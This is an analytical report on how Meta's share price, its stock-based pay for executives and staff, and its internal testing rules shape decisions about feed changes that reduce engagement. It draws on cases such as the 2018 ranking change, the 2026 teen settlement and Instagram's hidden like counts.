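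By the close on 1 February, the shares stood nearly 3 per cent above their price before the first announcement, while the S&P 500 had risen by about 2 per cent over the same three weeks. Investors may have decided that the ranking change would cost less than they had feared, or the strong results may have outweighed a cost they still expected, and we can't tell which from prices alone. Facebook also kept personalised ranking and changed what the ranking rewarded, so we can't infer from either price reaction how investors would value a newest-first feed.

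### The falls of July 2018 and February 2022

Facebook's shares fell 19 per cent on 26 July 2018, cutting its market value by about $119 billion. The company had reported slower revenue growth and a small drop in daily users in Europe, where new privacy rules had just taken effect. Its finance chief, David Wehner, had also warned that growth would slow further because of exchange rates, new privacy choices for users, and the promotion of formats such as Stories that earned less from advertising.

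Wehner gave investors a second reason to sell when he said that operating profit would fall from 44 per cent of revenue to the mid-thirties over several years. If revenue stayed the same, a drop from 44 to 35 per cent would cut profit by a fifth, about as much as the shares fell. The profit warning could therefore account for the whole fall, although investors had several other reasons to worry. January's ranking change may have contributed to the weaker outlook, but there is no way to estimate how much from the share price.

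Meta, as the company was by then called, had a still larger fall on 3 February 2022, losing about 26 per cent of its value on a day when the S&P 500 fell about 2.4 per cent. Facebook's daily users had declined for the first time, by about a million out of 1.9 billion. Zuckerberg spoke of competition from TikTok, and Meta was promoting Reels, its own short videos, which earned less per hour than its older formats. The company also forecast less revenue than analysts had expected.

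In the same results, Meta estimated that Apple's new limits on tracking iPhone users would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. Meta's operating profit in 2021 had been about $47 billion, so a permanent loss of that size, with no offsetting savings, would cut that profit by about 21 per cent. But investors had known about the change for many months and had presumably already allowed for some of the loss. The limits also lowered what Meta could charge for advertisements, which is separate from how it ranks posts.

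The case suggests that share prices fall sharply when engagement shows signs of stagnating, particularly when users seem to be moving to a rival. Investors might react differently to a deliberate change that lowers engagement a little and reduces the risk of lawsuits.

### When Meta accepted limits on teenage use

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to default time limits for teenagers and payments of up to about $18 billion to settle claims by most American states that its apps harm young people. Its shares were down 0.4 per cent in early trading, according to CNA's *Meta reaches settlement over social media case*. Newsday (2026) reported that they then rose by as much as 4 per cent and closed up about 1 per cent. A gain of that size is ordinary for Meta's shares, so it is very weak evidence of how investors viewed the settlement, even before adjusting for the wider market.

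It is also hard to say exactly when investors learned of the settlement. ABC Money's *Meta agrees teen social media settlement worth up to $16.7bn* (2026) reports that the court filing confirming the deal came about eleven hours after a Bloomberg report of settlement talks. Meta's shares had gained nearly 5 per cent over the week by that evening, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Stock Falls Premarket*, so most of the week's rise came before the day of the settlement. Some investors may have anticipated the deal, but Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager quoted by CNA, thought hardly anyone had expected it that day.

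Pavlik also said that the deal removed "a major overhang", meaning a risk that had been holding the share price down. Suppose investors had seen a 10 per cent chance that the states' cases would cost Meta $200 billion (both figures are invented). The expected cost would be $20 billion, so replacing it with a known cost of $10 billion would add $10 billion to the company's value, or about 0.7 per cent of the roughly $1.5 trillion Meta was then worth. Removing the risk could explain the whole rise even if investors also expected the limits to reduce revenue.

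When Meta (2026) announced the deal, it said it expected a legal charge of about $10 billion and otherwise left its guidance unchanged. But its revenue forecast ran only to the end of September, and the new limits still needed a judge's approval. The unchanged forecast is therefore almost no evidence of what the limits will cost in later years.

Analysts disagreed about that cost. The research firm Morningstar expected little effect, because American teenagers spend less than half an hour a day on Meta's apps on average, well below the new two-hour limit. Teenagers also make up less than 10 per cent of Meta's American users and bring in an even smaller share of revenue. Wells Fargo thought the deal could reduce teenage engagement, especially on Instagram, and BMO Capital saw risks to engagement, the number of advertisements and their price. If teenagers brought in 3 per cent of revenue and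 the limits cut their time by a tenth (again invented figures), revenue would fall by 0.3 per cent and the shares by about 0.7 per cent, which is too little to detect in one day's trading.

Morningstar considered teenagers more valuable for their lifetime revenue than for their current revenue, and it expected the lifetime revenue to remain largely intact. If the limits keep some teenagers from forming a habit, the loss will show up only years later, when they are adults and advertisers will pay more to reach them. The share price movement on one August afternoon can't show whether that will happen.

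The settlement also leaves personalised ranking in place. Teenagers can choose a feed without it, and parents can require one, but The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) notes that this feed is opt-in. Few people have taken up such options in the past, so investors had little reason to expect the ranking part of the deal to cost much.

Meta's warnings to investors are more cautious than Morningstar's forecast. With its third-quarter 2025 results, Meta (2025) warned that trials over harm to young people could cause a material loss, and that changes to personalised advertising in the European Union could reduce its revenue there. A year later it said that youth-related scrutiny and further trials could significantly affect its business and results. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose even risks they think unlikely, and Meta gave no probability or estimate of lost revenue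 with these warnings.

### Advertising income now pays for AI

Meta's AI plans make any lasting loss of engagement more damaging to the company. It expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* says this is nearly double the 2025 figure. The German report *Meta-Aktie tiefer* (2026) says the advertising business finances the expansion. Advertising made up about $63 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

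In the third quarter, Meta's operations generated $32.8 billion in cash, but its capital spending was $34.9 billion, so free cash flow (the cash left after that spending) was −$2.1 billion. Meta (2026) reported a positive free cash flow of $784 million for the previous quarter. If third-quarter revenue had been 5 per cent lower and nothing else had changed, the shortfall would have been about $5 billion before any tax saving. Meta held $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it could have covered a gap of that size for some time.

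The spending also makes profit more sensitive to lost revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, operating profit was 40 per cent of revenue. A year later it was 20 per cent, or 35 per cent without the $9.9 billion charge for the settlement with the states. By the formula above, with no cost savings, the fall from 40 to 35 per cent raises p from 2.5 to 2.8. In *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) attributes the squeeze on profit to both the settlements and the AI spending. The legal charge made up nearly half of the year-on-year increase in quarterly costs, but it is a one-off, whereas Meta will pay to run the data centres for years.

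Meta could postpone some data centres if advertising income fell, which would raise s in the formula and reduce shareholders' losses. But some of that spending supports the feed. Meta says its AI investments already bring in substantial extra advertising revenue through "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization". Sharma and Kyal (2026) also credit AI with improving engagement and ad targeting in *Meta postQ*, their analysis of the second quarter. A less engaging feed would therefore leave Meta with less money for AI and lower the return on some of what it has already built.

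Meta's share price may soon matter more to these plans. The company is creating a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise money for investment and partly to pay employees. At a higher share price, it can raise the same amount by issuing fewer shares, which dilutes existing owners less.

Meta's shares fell in after-hours trading in October 2025 after the company projected higher expenses for 2026, despite strong results (The Independent, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025). Freedom Bunker puts the eventual drop at 11 per cent, more than twice the fall that followed the ranking announcement of January 2018.

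The reaction to Meta's third-quarter results of 2026 shows how little an outsider can learn from such a day, because an event study would combine the effects of several pieces of news into a single number. On 21 October, a few hours before Meta published the results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion in a case about privacy and deception. The shares still rose by as much as 7 per cent after the results. They then lost most of that gain when the finance chief, Susan Li, warned that Muse, Meta's AI model, would need significant investment to reach more users. The next morning they were down about 3 per cent, which *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) attributed to the cost of AI. Investors had also just learned that the number of advertisements shown had grown by 10 per cent over the year, less than analysts had expected, while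 the average price had risen by 14 per cent.

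## Stock pay and bonuses of staff and executives

When Meta's share price falls, its staff lose money mainly on their restricted stock units (RSUs), shares they have not yet received. A few executives now also have stock options, which can lose a much larger percentage of their value than the shares do.

### From grant to payout

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver one share later. Meta grants an employee RSUs, and a batch vests (becomes hers) every quarter, usually over four years. On each vesting date she receives shares, minus some that Meta holds back to pay her income tax. She can keep or sell the rest. If she leaves, she loses any RSUs that have not vested.

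The company fixes the number of RSUs at the start, so their value moves with the share price. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a document companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, reports that Meta set aside $22 million in RSUs for its chief product officer, Christopher Cox, in March 2025. Meta divided that sum by $701.32, a recent average share price, and gave him 31,370 units. By the grant date the share price was $586, so the units were worth only $18.4 million. About 1,960 of them vest each quarter.

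A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the strike. Options vest over time, and the holder can then choose to exercise them by paying the strike and receiving the share. With a strike of $500 and a share price of $616, the holder gains $116 per option by exercising. If the share price is below $500, exercising is pointless because the share costs less on the market.

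Here is what happens to 1,000 RSUs and 1,000 such options when the share price falls from $616:

| | Share at $616 | After a 10% fall ($554.40) | After a 20% fall ($492.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 RSUs | $616,000 | $554,400 | $492,800 |
| 1,000 options, $500 strike, if exercised | $116,000 | $54,400 | $0 |

A 10 per cent fall takes 10 per cent from the RSUs and about 53 per cent from the exercise value of the options. As long as the share price S stays above the strike K,

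percentage change in exercise value = S / (S − K) × percentage change in share price

and here S / (S − K) is 616 / 116, or 5.3. In dollars, both holders lose the same $61,600. But for the $116,000 that the options were worth on exercise, the company could have given about 188 RSUs, which would lose only $11,600.

These figures do not include the chance that the share price recovers before the options expire. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price options, does. Assuming share price volatility of 35 per cent a year and an interest rate of 4 per cent, an option with two years left is worth about $200 when the share is at $616 and $152 after the 10 per cent fall, a drop of 24 per cent. An employee who can wait therefore loses less, in percentage terms, than one who has to exercise now.

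Meta forbids its staff to hedge, for example by buying contracts that pay out if its shares fall. Staff can therefore reduce their exposure to the share price only by selling shares after they vest.

### How much staff and executives hold

Meta recorded $20.4 billion of share-based pay in 2025, up from $16.7 billion in 2024, or about a tenth of its revenue in both years. Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, recorded about $22.8 billion in 2024, or 6.5 per cent of revenue, though most of its staff do not work on YouTube's recommendations.

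At the end of 2025, Meta's employees other than its top executives held about 115 million unvested restricted stock units. Meta had 78,865 employees, so the average was about 1,460 units each, worth around $900,000 at a share price of $616. A typical employee probably had much less, because Meta gave some AI researchers very large grants. The median employee's total pay for 2025, including stock, was $388,200.

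Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, takes a salary of $1 and receives no bonus or new stock. The board's pay committee believes the shares he already has are enough to align his interests with those of other shareholders. His shares make up about 13.5 per cent of the company and carry most of the 60.8 per cent of votes he controls.

In the earlier example, a permanent loss of 5 per cent of revenue lowered Meta's share price by 12 per cent. The table applies that fall to these holdings, again starting from $616:

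| Holding | Value at $616 | Loss from a 12% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's shares (341.8 million) | $211 billion | $25 billion |
| Cox's shares (303,000) | $187 million | $22 million |
| Cox's unvested RSUs (89,000) | $55 million | $6.6 million |
| Average employee's unvested RSUs (1,460) | $900,000 | $108,000 |

Zuckerberg alone would lose about three times as much as all the staff together would lose on their unvested RSUs.

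Meta's executives have already been through a far larger fall, when the company's shares lost 64 per cent in 2022. American companies must publish a figure called "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of unvested stock. For Meta's top executives other than Zuckerberg, this figure averaged minus $35 million in 2022, compared with $22 million in the ordinary pay table, which counts stock at its value when granted. The shares nearly tripled the next year, and average compensation actually paid rose to $78 million. The executives did not have to hand any money back in 2022, but the figures give an idea of how much a change in the share price can matter to them.

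They can limit this risk by selling shares. Meta requires an executive to own only 24,400 shares or $4 million worth, whichever is less, after five years in the job. Cox received $49 million in vesting shares in 2025. If Meta pays staff in its planned non-voting shares, they would have the same kind of financial stake but no vote.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has no listed shares, so its staff cannot sell theirs on a stock exchange. Instead, the company offers to buy them back from time to time. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the latest offer was $200.41 a share, 5.5 per cent more than about six months earlier, and valued the company at more than $330 billion. A change to TikTok's ranking would affect what staff receive only when ByteDance next made an offer. Staff would still have a reason to care about revenue if they expected it to affect the price, but ByteDance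 sets the price and timing of the offers and also controls the feed.

### Options that pay only if Meta grows enormously

In March 2026, Meta gave its top executives stock options for the first time since it went public in 2012, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026). It wanted to keep them while it spent heavily on AI. *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) reports that Cox, the technology chief Andrew Bosworth, the operating chief Javier Olivan and the finance chief Susan Li each received 653,865 options. The options' strike prices range from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12.

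Meta's share price was then $592.92, so it had to rise by 88 per cent to reach the lowest strike. If it reached the highest strike, Meta would be worth more than $9 trillion, according to Dey and Paul of Reuters. Each executive's options would then be worth about $626 million. All of that would come from the options with lower strikes, since exercising an option gains nothing when the share price equals its strike.

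The options vest if the share price meets its targets by 14 February 2028. If it doesn't, they still vest in instalments until August 2030, and they expire in March 2031. Options that vest late are worth little to the executives unless the share price rises above a strike price.

The effect of these options on decisions about the feed is unclear. They have no exercise value at a share price of $616, and a 10 per cent fall would not change that. But after such a fall, the price would have to roughly double to reach the lowest strike, instead of rising by 81 per cent, so an executive who hopes to exercise the options has a reason to protect engagement. If Meta's AI plans succeed on the scale the options require, though, losing a few per cent of feed revenue may make little difference.

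The options also give executives less reason to worry about lawsuits. If a court penalty cut the share price from $616 to $450, the exercise value of the options would stay at zero. But the 79,324 RSUs that Cox, Bosworth and Olivan each received with the options would lose 27 per cent of their value, or about $13 million per executive. Robin Ferracone, a pay adviser quoted by Fortune (2026), says such awards "create undue risk-taking". Meta told the magazine the awards were a "big bet" that would pay only if the company did so well that all shareholders gained.

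Chen and Yu compare Meta's options with the awards Tesla gave Elon Musk. Musk had ten years to meet operational milestones as well as market value targets, while Meta's executives have about half as long and need to meet only market value targets. They could therefore receive their full awards even if Meta made no progress on reducing harm to users, as long as the harm did not hold down the share price.

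### What executive bonuses reward

Meta calculates an executive's yearly cash bonus as

bonus = eligible salary × target percentage × company performance percentage

Cox's bonus for 2025 was $999,039 × 200% × 115%, or about $2.3 million. Meta raised the target from 75% to 200% that year to bring the executives' cash pay closer to the middle of the range at similar companies.

The pay committee chooses the performance percentage at its discretion. For 2025 it had four priorities, without weights or numerical targets: "build awesome things", make the business successful, make progress on societal issues related to the business, and tell people about the company's work. In explaining the 115 per cent, the committee cited a 22 per cent rise in revenue, "the continued growth and engagement across our family of apps", smart glasses and other wearables, and the hiring of AI staff. It said it had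 considered results on all the priorities, but gave no example of progress on societal issues.

Engagement counts towards executive bonuses, but no formula sets how much an extra minute on Instagram adds to them. Revenue is the only financial measure Meta names as linking executive pay to performance, and it has no fixed weight either. One percentage point on the company score adds about $20,000 to Cox's bonus. A 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost him more than $500,000 on his unvested RSUs alone, so his stock gives him a much stronger reason to care about a change to the feed than his bonus does.

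A shareholder proposal for the May 2026 annual meeting asked the pay committee to report on whether it could explicitly tie part of executive pay to improvements in child safety. ICCR (2026), a coalition of mainly religious investors, argued that executives had known about harm to children for nearly a decade without acting, and that lawsuits and new regulation now threatened shareholders. The board opposed the proposal, saying that the bonus plan already covers societal issues and that the committee is best placed to design executive pay.

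There is some evidence that such targets work at other companies. *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) found that companies which adopted social or environmental pay targets later had a higher market value and lower emissions. But a target inside Meta's cash bonus would be a weak incentive. If child safety decided a fifth of Cox's bonus, about $460,000 would depend on it. He would lose the same amount on his shares and RSUs if the share price fell by 0.2 per cent, and a permanent loss of less than 0.1 per cent of revenue could cause that fall. If a safety measure cost Meta more revenue than that, he would be better off without it, unless it also reduced the risk of lawsuits.

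A November 2026 shareholder lawsuit accuses Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders of putting profit before the protection of young users (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*). The allegation is untested. The pay documents show that executives had a financial motive, but not that they acted on it.

### Why an engineer's own shares matter little

Suppose an engineer finds a harmful signal in the ranking, and dropping it would permanently cost Meta 0.1 per cent of its revenue, or about $200 million a year. On the earlier estimate, the shares would fall by about 0.24 per cent, and an engineer with $900,000 in unvested RSUs would lose about $2,200. If opposing the change gave her a one-in-a-hundred chance of stopping it, she could expect to save about $22. Almost any concern about users would outweigh that, as would the effort of arguing against the change.

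Each employee's work has a tiny effect on the share price, and other shareholders take most of the gain. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer (2005), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, concluded that companies seem to give options to ordinary staff more to attract and keep people who believe in the company than to make them work harder.

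The engineer's loss becomes serious only if the change is large. If removing the ranking cut revenue by 5 per cent, the engineer would lose about $108,000. But Zuckerberg and his senior executives, rather than any individual engineer, decide whether to remove the ranking for everyone, and they have millions or billions of dollars at stake.

The engineer's unvested RSUs can still affect what she does, because she would lose all of them if she resigned or Meta dismissed her. A quarrel with her managers could therefore put the full $900,000 at risk even if the share price didn't change, although a new employer might replace part of it. This gives her a reason to stay quiet if her managers want to keep a harmful signal, and to help if they want to remove it. That reason may have felt more pressing in 2026, when job cuts were a real possibility. Meta had 15 per cent fewer employees in September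 than a year earlier.

### Bonuses and promotions that depend on engagement

A bonus avoids the free-rider problem if it depends on what the engineer's own team achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she earns $200,000 and has a target bonus of 15 per cent, or $30,000. Her performance rating raises the bonus by 25 per cent if her team meets its engagement goal and leaves it unchanged if the team misses. If dropping the harmful signal makes the team miss its goal, she loses $7,500 that year, more than 300 times the $22 she could expect to save on her shares by opposing the change. A missed promotion could cost her more, since it would lower her pay for years.

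The size of this incentive depends on the goal managers set. If they judge the same team by how few users report bad experiences, she could earn the larger bonus by removing the signal. Changing her goal would cost the company far less than taking away her stock.

Facebook is the best-documented case. Before 2019, its staff bonuses depended partly on company-wide factors that included user growth and how much people shared. Early that year, Zuckerberg told employees that progress on social problems would count too. We can't infer from these company-wide factors how individual teams set their goals. A team could still have a target for comments or time spent even if the company-wide bonus did not depend on one.

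Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, told a United States Senate hearing in October 2021 that staff bonuses depended on meaningful social interactions (MSI), the weighted count of comments, reactions and reshares that Facebook made a ranking goal in 2018. A senator had asked her why Zuckerberg was reluctant to drop one harmful ranking signal if doing so lowered MSI. Haugen replied that many people would have missed their bonuses if MSI had fallen. She called this explanation the best theory that she and the journalist Jeff Horwitz had come up with, and stressed that it was their interpretation.

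Haugen's testimony is better evidence that such bonuses existed than that they drove the decision. Zuckerberg received no bonus himself. He might have worried, as Haugen also suggested, that staff would leave if their pay fell. But he could have paid the bonuses anyway or changed the target, and either would have been cheap for a company of Facebook's size. Concern about engagement, or a belief that MSI measured something good for users, would explain his reluctance at least as well.

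Karen Hao's *How Facebook Got Addicted to Spreading Misinformation* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) reports that employees learned to drop projects that met resistance and work on what their managers wanted, because their performance reviews and pay depended on completing projects. If managers regularly reject changes that lower engagement, staff who care about their reviews will stop proposing them, even if no bonus is tied to the time users spend on the platform.

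In 2012 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. John Doerr, the investor who introduced Google to its system of goals, describes this in *Measure What Matters* (2018). He also recommends keeping such goals separate from pay, and writes that they make up a third or less of performance ratings at Google. A company-wide target for viewing time is therefore weak evidence of how anyone's bonus is set, though managers may still promote the people who help to reach it.

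### Vesting and short-term decisions

An executive whose stock is about to vest, and can then be sold, has a reason to raise the share price now, even if that hurts the company later. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, 2017) compared American companies by how much of the chief executive's stock was due to vest in the coming year. Companies where more was due to vest had slower growth in research and development spending and were more likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts by a narrow margin.

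Companies had usually set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the executives probably did not choose them to suit current conditions. That makes it more likely that vesting affected the decisions. In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (2018), Edmans and colleagues found that companies also released more optional good news in months when the chief executive's stock vested. The share price rose briefly, and chief executives often sold during the rise.

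Neither study looked at feeds, but a safer ranking resembles research spending in that its benefits, such as fewer lawsuits or more loyal users, may take years to appear. The company loses revenue sooner, so an executive with stock about to vest might delay the change.

At Meta this pressure would be fairly steady, since executives' RSUs vest every quarter. It would not apply to Zuckerberg, who receives no new stock. His very large permanent holding gives him a reason to care about the company's value many years from now, including the cost of lawsuits. If he keeps a harmful ranking, he may think it will remain profitable even after the legal costs, or doubt that it causes the harm.

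For ordinary staff, the most relevant study concerns accounting fraud. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their accounts. Among those companies, those that gave more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. This fits the idea that a stake in the share price discourages people from speaking out. But a whistleblower who exposes fraud can bring the share price down almost at once, while an engineer who suggests dropping a ranking signal usually cannot. The study is therefore more relevant to leaking evidence of harm than to fixing the harm inside the company.

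### Staff who objected anyway

Many people at these companies have acted against their own financial interest. Haugen and Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified to Congress about harms the company knew about. Brian Boland, a Facebook vice-president, left in 2020 after eleven years because of his concerns about the company, and later testified to the Senate. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who had worked on fake accounts, turned down about $64,000 in severance because accepting it would have stopped her from criticising Facebook publicly. In June 2020, hundreds of employees stopped work in protest at Zuckerberg's decision to leave up a post by Donald Trump, though their protest was about moderation rather than ranking.

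These cases show that stock pay does not silence everyone, but how many people it does silence is unknown, because nobody can count the employees who noticed a harm and said nothing. Many critics spoke publicly only after they had left, when they no longer had unvested RSUs to lose. Stock pay may even have helped some of them leave, since an employee who has sold several years' worth of shares can more easily afford to resign.

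Staff at AI companies have also asked for limits that could cost them money. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed a letter calling for tools to pace AI development. Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and limits that applied to every company might not put any one employer at a disadvantage.

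## How companies decide on changes that cost engagement

An employee who finds that a feed is doing harm needs her team to build a fix, test it on a sample of users and persuade managers to launch it. The proposal can fail at any of these steps. Most of what outsiders know about this process concerns Facebook and Instagram, because Frances Haugen copied many internal documents before leaving Facebook in 2021, and lawsuits have since revealed many more.

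### From finding a problem to launching a fix

Facebook's own researchers found many of the problems. In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, reported extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), the company realised its algorithms were responsible for the groups' growth.

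Managers can stop a fix early by refusing to fund the engineers needed to build it. In its lawsuit against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) describes two such refusals. In April 2019 a vice-president, David Ginsberg, asked Mark Zuckerberg for more engineers to work on compulsive use. Susan Li, now the finance chief, replied that the leadership had declined. In August 2021 Nick Clegg asked for staff to work on teenagers' well-being. Zuckerberg did not answer for months, and when Clegg sent a smaller request in November, Li replied that staffing was too "constrained". These are the state's allegations, though the complaint quotes internal emails. The refusals are also weak evidence that anyone feared losing engagement, since other projects needed the same engineers.

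Once a fix exists, the team gives it to a random sample of users and compares them with everyone else. It checks whether the harm has fallen. It also checks guardrail metrics, which are measures such as time spent or revenue that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. In the simplest version, a change passes if

harm falls, and (loss on guardrail k) ≤ (limit k) for every guardrail k

Under this rule, even a very large benefit cannot make up for a loss slightly over the limit. Managers can make exceptions, and Zuckerberg or Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, decided several of the disputed cases themselves.

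Revenue is sometimes one of the guardrails. Before launching a feature that reminds people to take a break, Instagram forecast its effect on time spent, revenue and views of Stories. The forecast appears in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The districts chose its quotations to support their case. In many other decisions, staff mentioned only engagement measures, such as sessions (the number of times people open the app), daily users or meaningful social interactions (MSI). Protecting sessions also protects advertising income.

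Meta also sets safety guardrails. The districts cite a technical document under which a change to the ranking could worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24 per cent for teenagers, but only 0.1 per cent for users in general. They conclude that Meta protected teenagers less, and Meta's own expert called that reading "intuitively plausible". The limit for teenagers may also be looser because they are a smaller group, so measurements of them are noisier and a tight limit would raise more false alarms.

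Even when a company limits the harm each change can do, the harms can add up. Instagram made more than 100 changes to Reels, its short-video feature, in the first half of 2021, and by an internal count 17 of them had made safety problems worse. If each had worsened safety by 0.24 per cent, the total would have been about 4 per cent. A former employee testified that the company had not tested how the changes would interact.

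Engagement is also much easier to measure than well-being. Suppose that people spend an average of 30 minutes a day on an app, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and that a test has 5 million users in each group (all the numbers here are invented). The standard error of the difference between the groups is

40 × √(2 / 5,000,000) = 0.025 minutes

or about 0.08 per cent of the average. A fall of 0.3 per cent in time spent would stand out clearly. Now suppose that 5,000 people in each group answer a survey, and 30 per cent say the app makes them feel worse. The standard error is then

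√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 5,000) = 0.009

or 0.9 percentage points. If the change lowered the share from 30 to 29 per cent, the company could not distinguish that from chance. Across a hundred million users, though, it would mean a million fewer people feeling worse. One Meta employee complained that survey measures "don't have a level playing ground with behavioral metrics like sessions". A team can lose this contest even if its managers care equally about users and revenue.

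### The weight on comments and reshares

Zuckerberg presented Facebook's ranking change of January 2018 as a sacrifice of time spent on the site. But Hagey and Horwitz, using documents that Haugen had copied, reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) that staff wanted the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Its points system for measuring success gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers for how close the person interacting was to the person who had posted.

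Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in tests that August, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. The company had given up some time spent to protect another kind of engagement, so the change is weak evidence that it would accept a loss of engagement overall.

The new ranking also did harm. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshares, and many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best, although he had a commercial interest in how Facebook ranked BuzzFeed's articles. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent.

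The data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share as they passed down a chain of reshares. A simplified version of the score is

score = D + d × S

where D is the points expected from the user who sees the post, S is the points expected from people further down the chain, and d is the weight on them. Suppose a family photo has D = 3 and S = 1, and a false story about a vaccine has D = 2 and S = 6. With d = 1, the false story wins by 8 to 4. With d = 0, the photo wins by 3 to 2.

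In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced this boost for posts about civic and health matters, after early tests showed that doing so limited false content. That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She reported afterwards that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Haugen offered her theory about staff bonuses to explain this decision. No figures for the expected benefit or the expected loss of MSI are public, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss Zuckerberg would have considered material.

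In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said the company had decided that, for sensitive subjects, the downsides of engagement signals outweighed the benefits. By then users had complained in surveys about politics, and critics had blamed Facebook for its role before the Capitol riot of January 2021. Facebook had now accepted part of what Stepanov's team had wanted about sixteen months earlier.

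In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware judge also described Zuckerberg as refusing ranking changes that reduced engagement (Laster, 2024). This does not independently confirm the newspaper account, because the judge had to assume at that stage of the case that the shareholder's allegations were true, and those allegations came from the same series of articles.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

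Facebook's test of demoting posts that users would call "bad for the world" is the clearest example of a team weakening a fix until the company approved it. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. The team then trained a model to predict these answers and moved the worst posts down the feed.

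The first version reduced objectionable content, but the team wrote, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The second version covered more posts but demoted each one less. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first version, but sessions and time spent held steady, and managers approved it.

The team seems to have dropped the stronger version before any executive had to refuse it. If staff know which results executives will reject, the records may contain few refusals. Facebook's second version was still better for users than no change, and it caused no measurable loss of engagement.

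Other proposals failed for reasons besides revenue, including politics. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed a plan to notify people who had interacted with false news, because most of the notifications would have gone to those who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this area, disputed that and said the tool had not worked well enough.

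### Like counts, reminders and recommendations on Instagram

In 2019 Instagram began testing feeds without visible like counts, under the name Project Daisy. Like counts are separate from ranking, but the tests are unusually informative because they measured both the benefit to users and the loss of engagement and revenue. According to the school districts' brief, hiding the counts reduced how often people compared themselves with others by a statistically significant amount, and researchers considered it one of the best-supported ways to improve well-being. Time spent fell by 0.29 per cent and advertising revenue by 1 per cent.

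Revenue therefore fell by 3.4 per cent for each per cent of time lost, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed most of the cost. There were good reasons to expect a ratio below 1 for changes to the feed, and the brief does not explain why this one was higher.

Zuckerberg liked the idea of hiding like counts but remained "unconvinced" that a full launch would be positive. The company shelved the project in 2020 and released it as an option in 2021. Between January 2023 and March 2025, only 3.48 per cent of young Instagram users turned it on. If the revenue figure covers the whole company, a permanent 1 per cent loss of revenue would lower Meta's share price by about 2.4 per cent, based on its 2025 accounts, and the value of Zuckerberg's holding by about $5 billion. Nothing in the brief suggests that he made this calculation.

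Staff knew the break reminder would work best if it was on by default, because most users never look for such tools. Managers would not let the team test this version on new teenage users. They regarded it as a "one-way door", meaning a feature the company could not withdraw without looking bad. A planning document also said the team would disregard versions with "material ecosystem regressions", the company's term for losses in measures such as growth, engagement and revenue.

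Instagram launched the reminder as an option in 2021, after forecasting that it would not affect time spent or revenue and that more than 99 per cent of teenagers would not use it. Take-up was 0.45 per cent, and an option with so little use will pass almost any engagement guardrail. The company said publicly that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them, which could be true even though so few set them.

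A researcher who suggested a newest-first feed at Instagram testified that colleagues laughed at the idea the first time and said it was impossible because it would lower engagement. Internal research from 2020 found that many teenagers would have chosen this change above any other.

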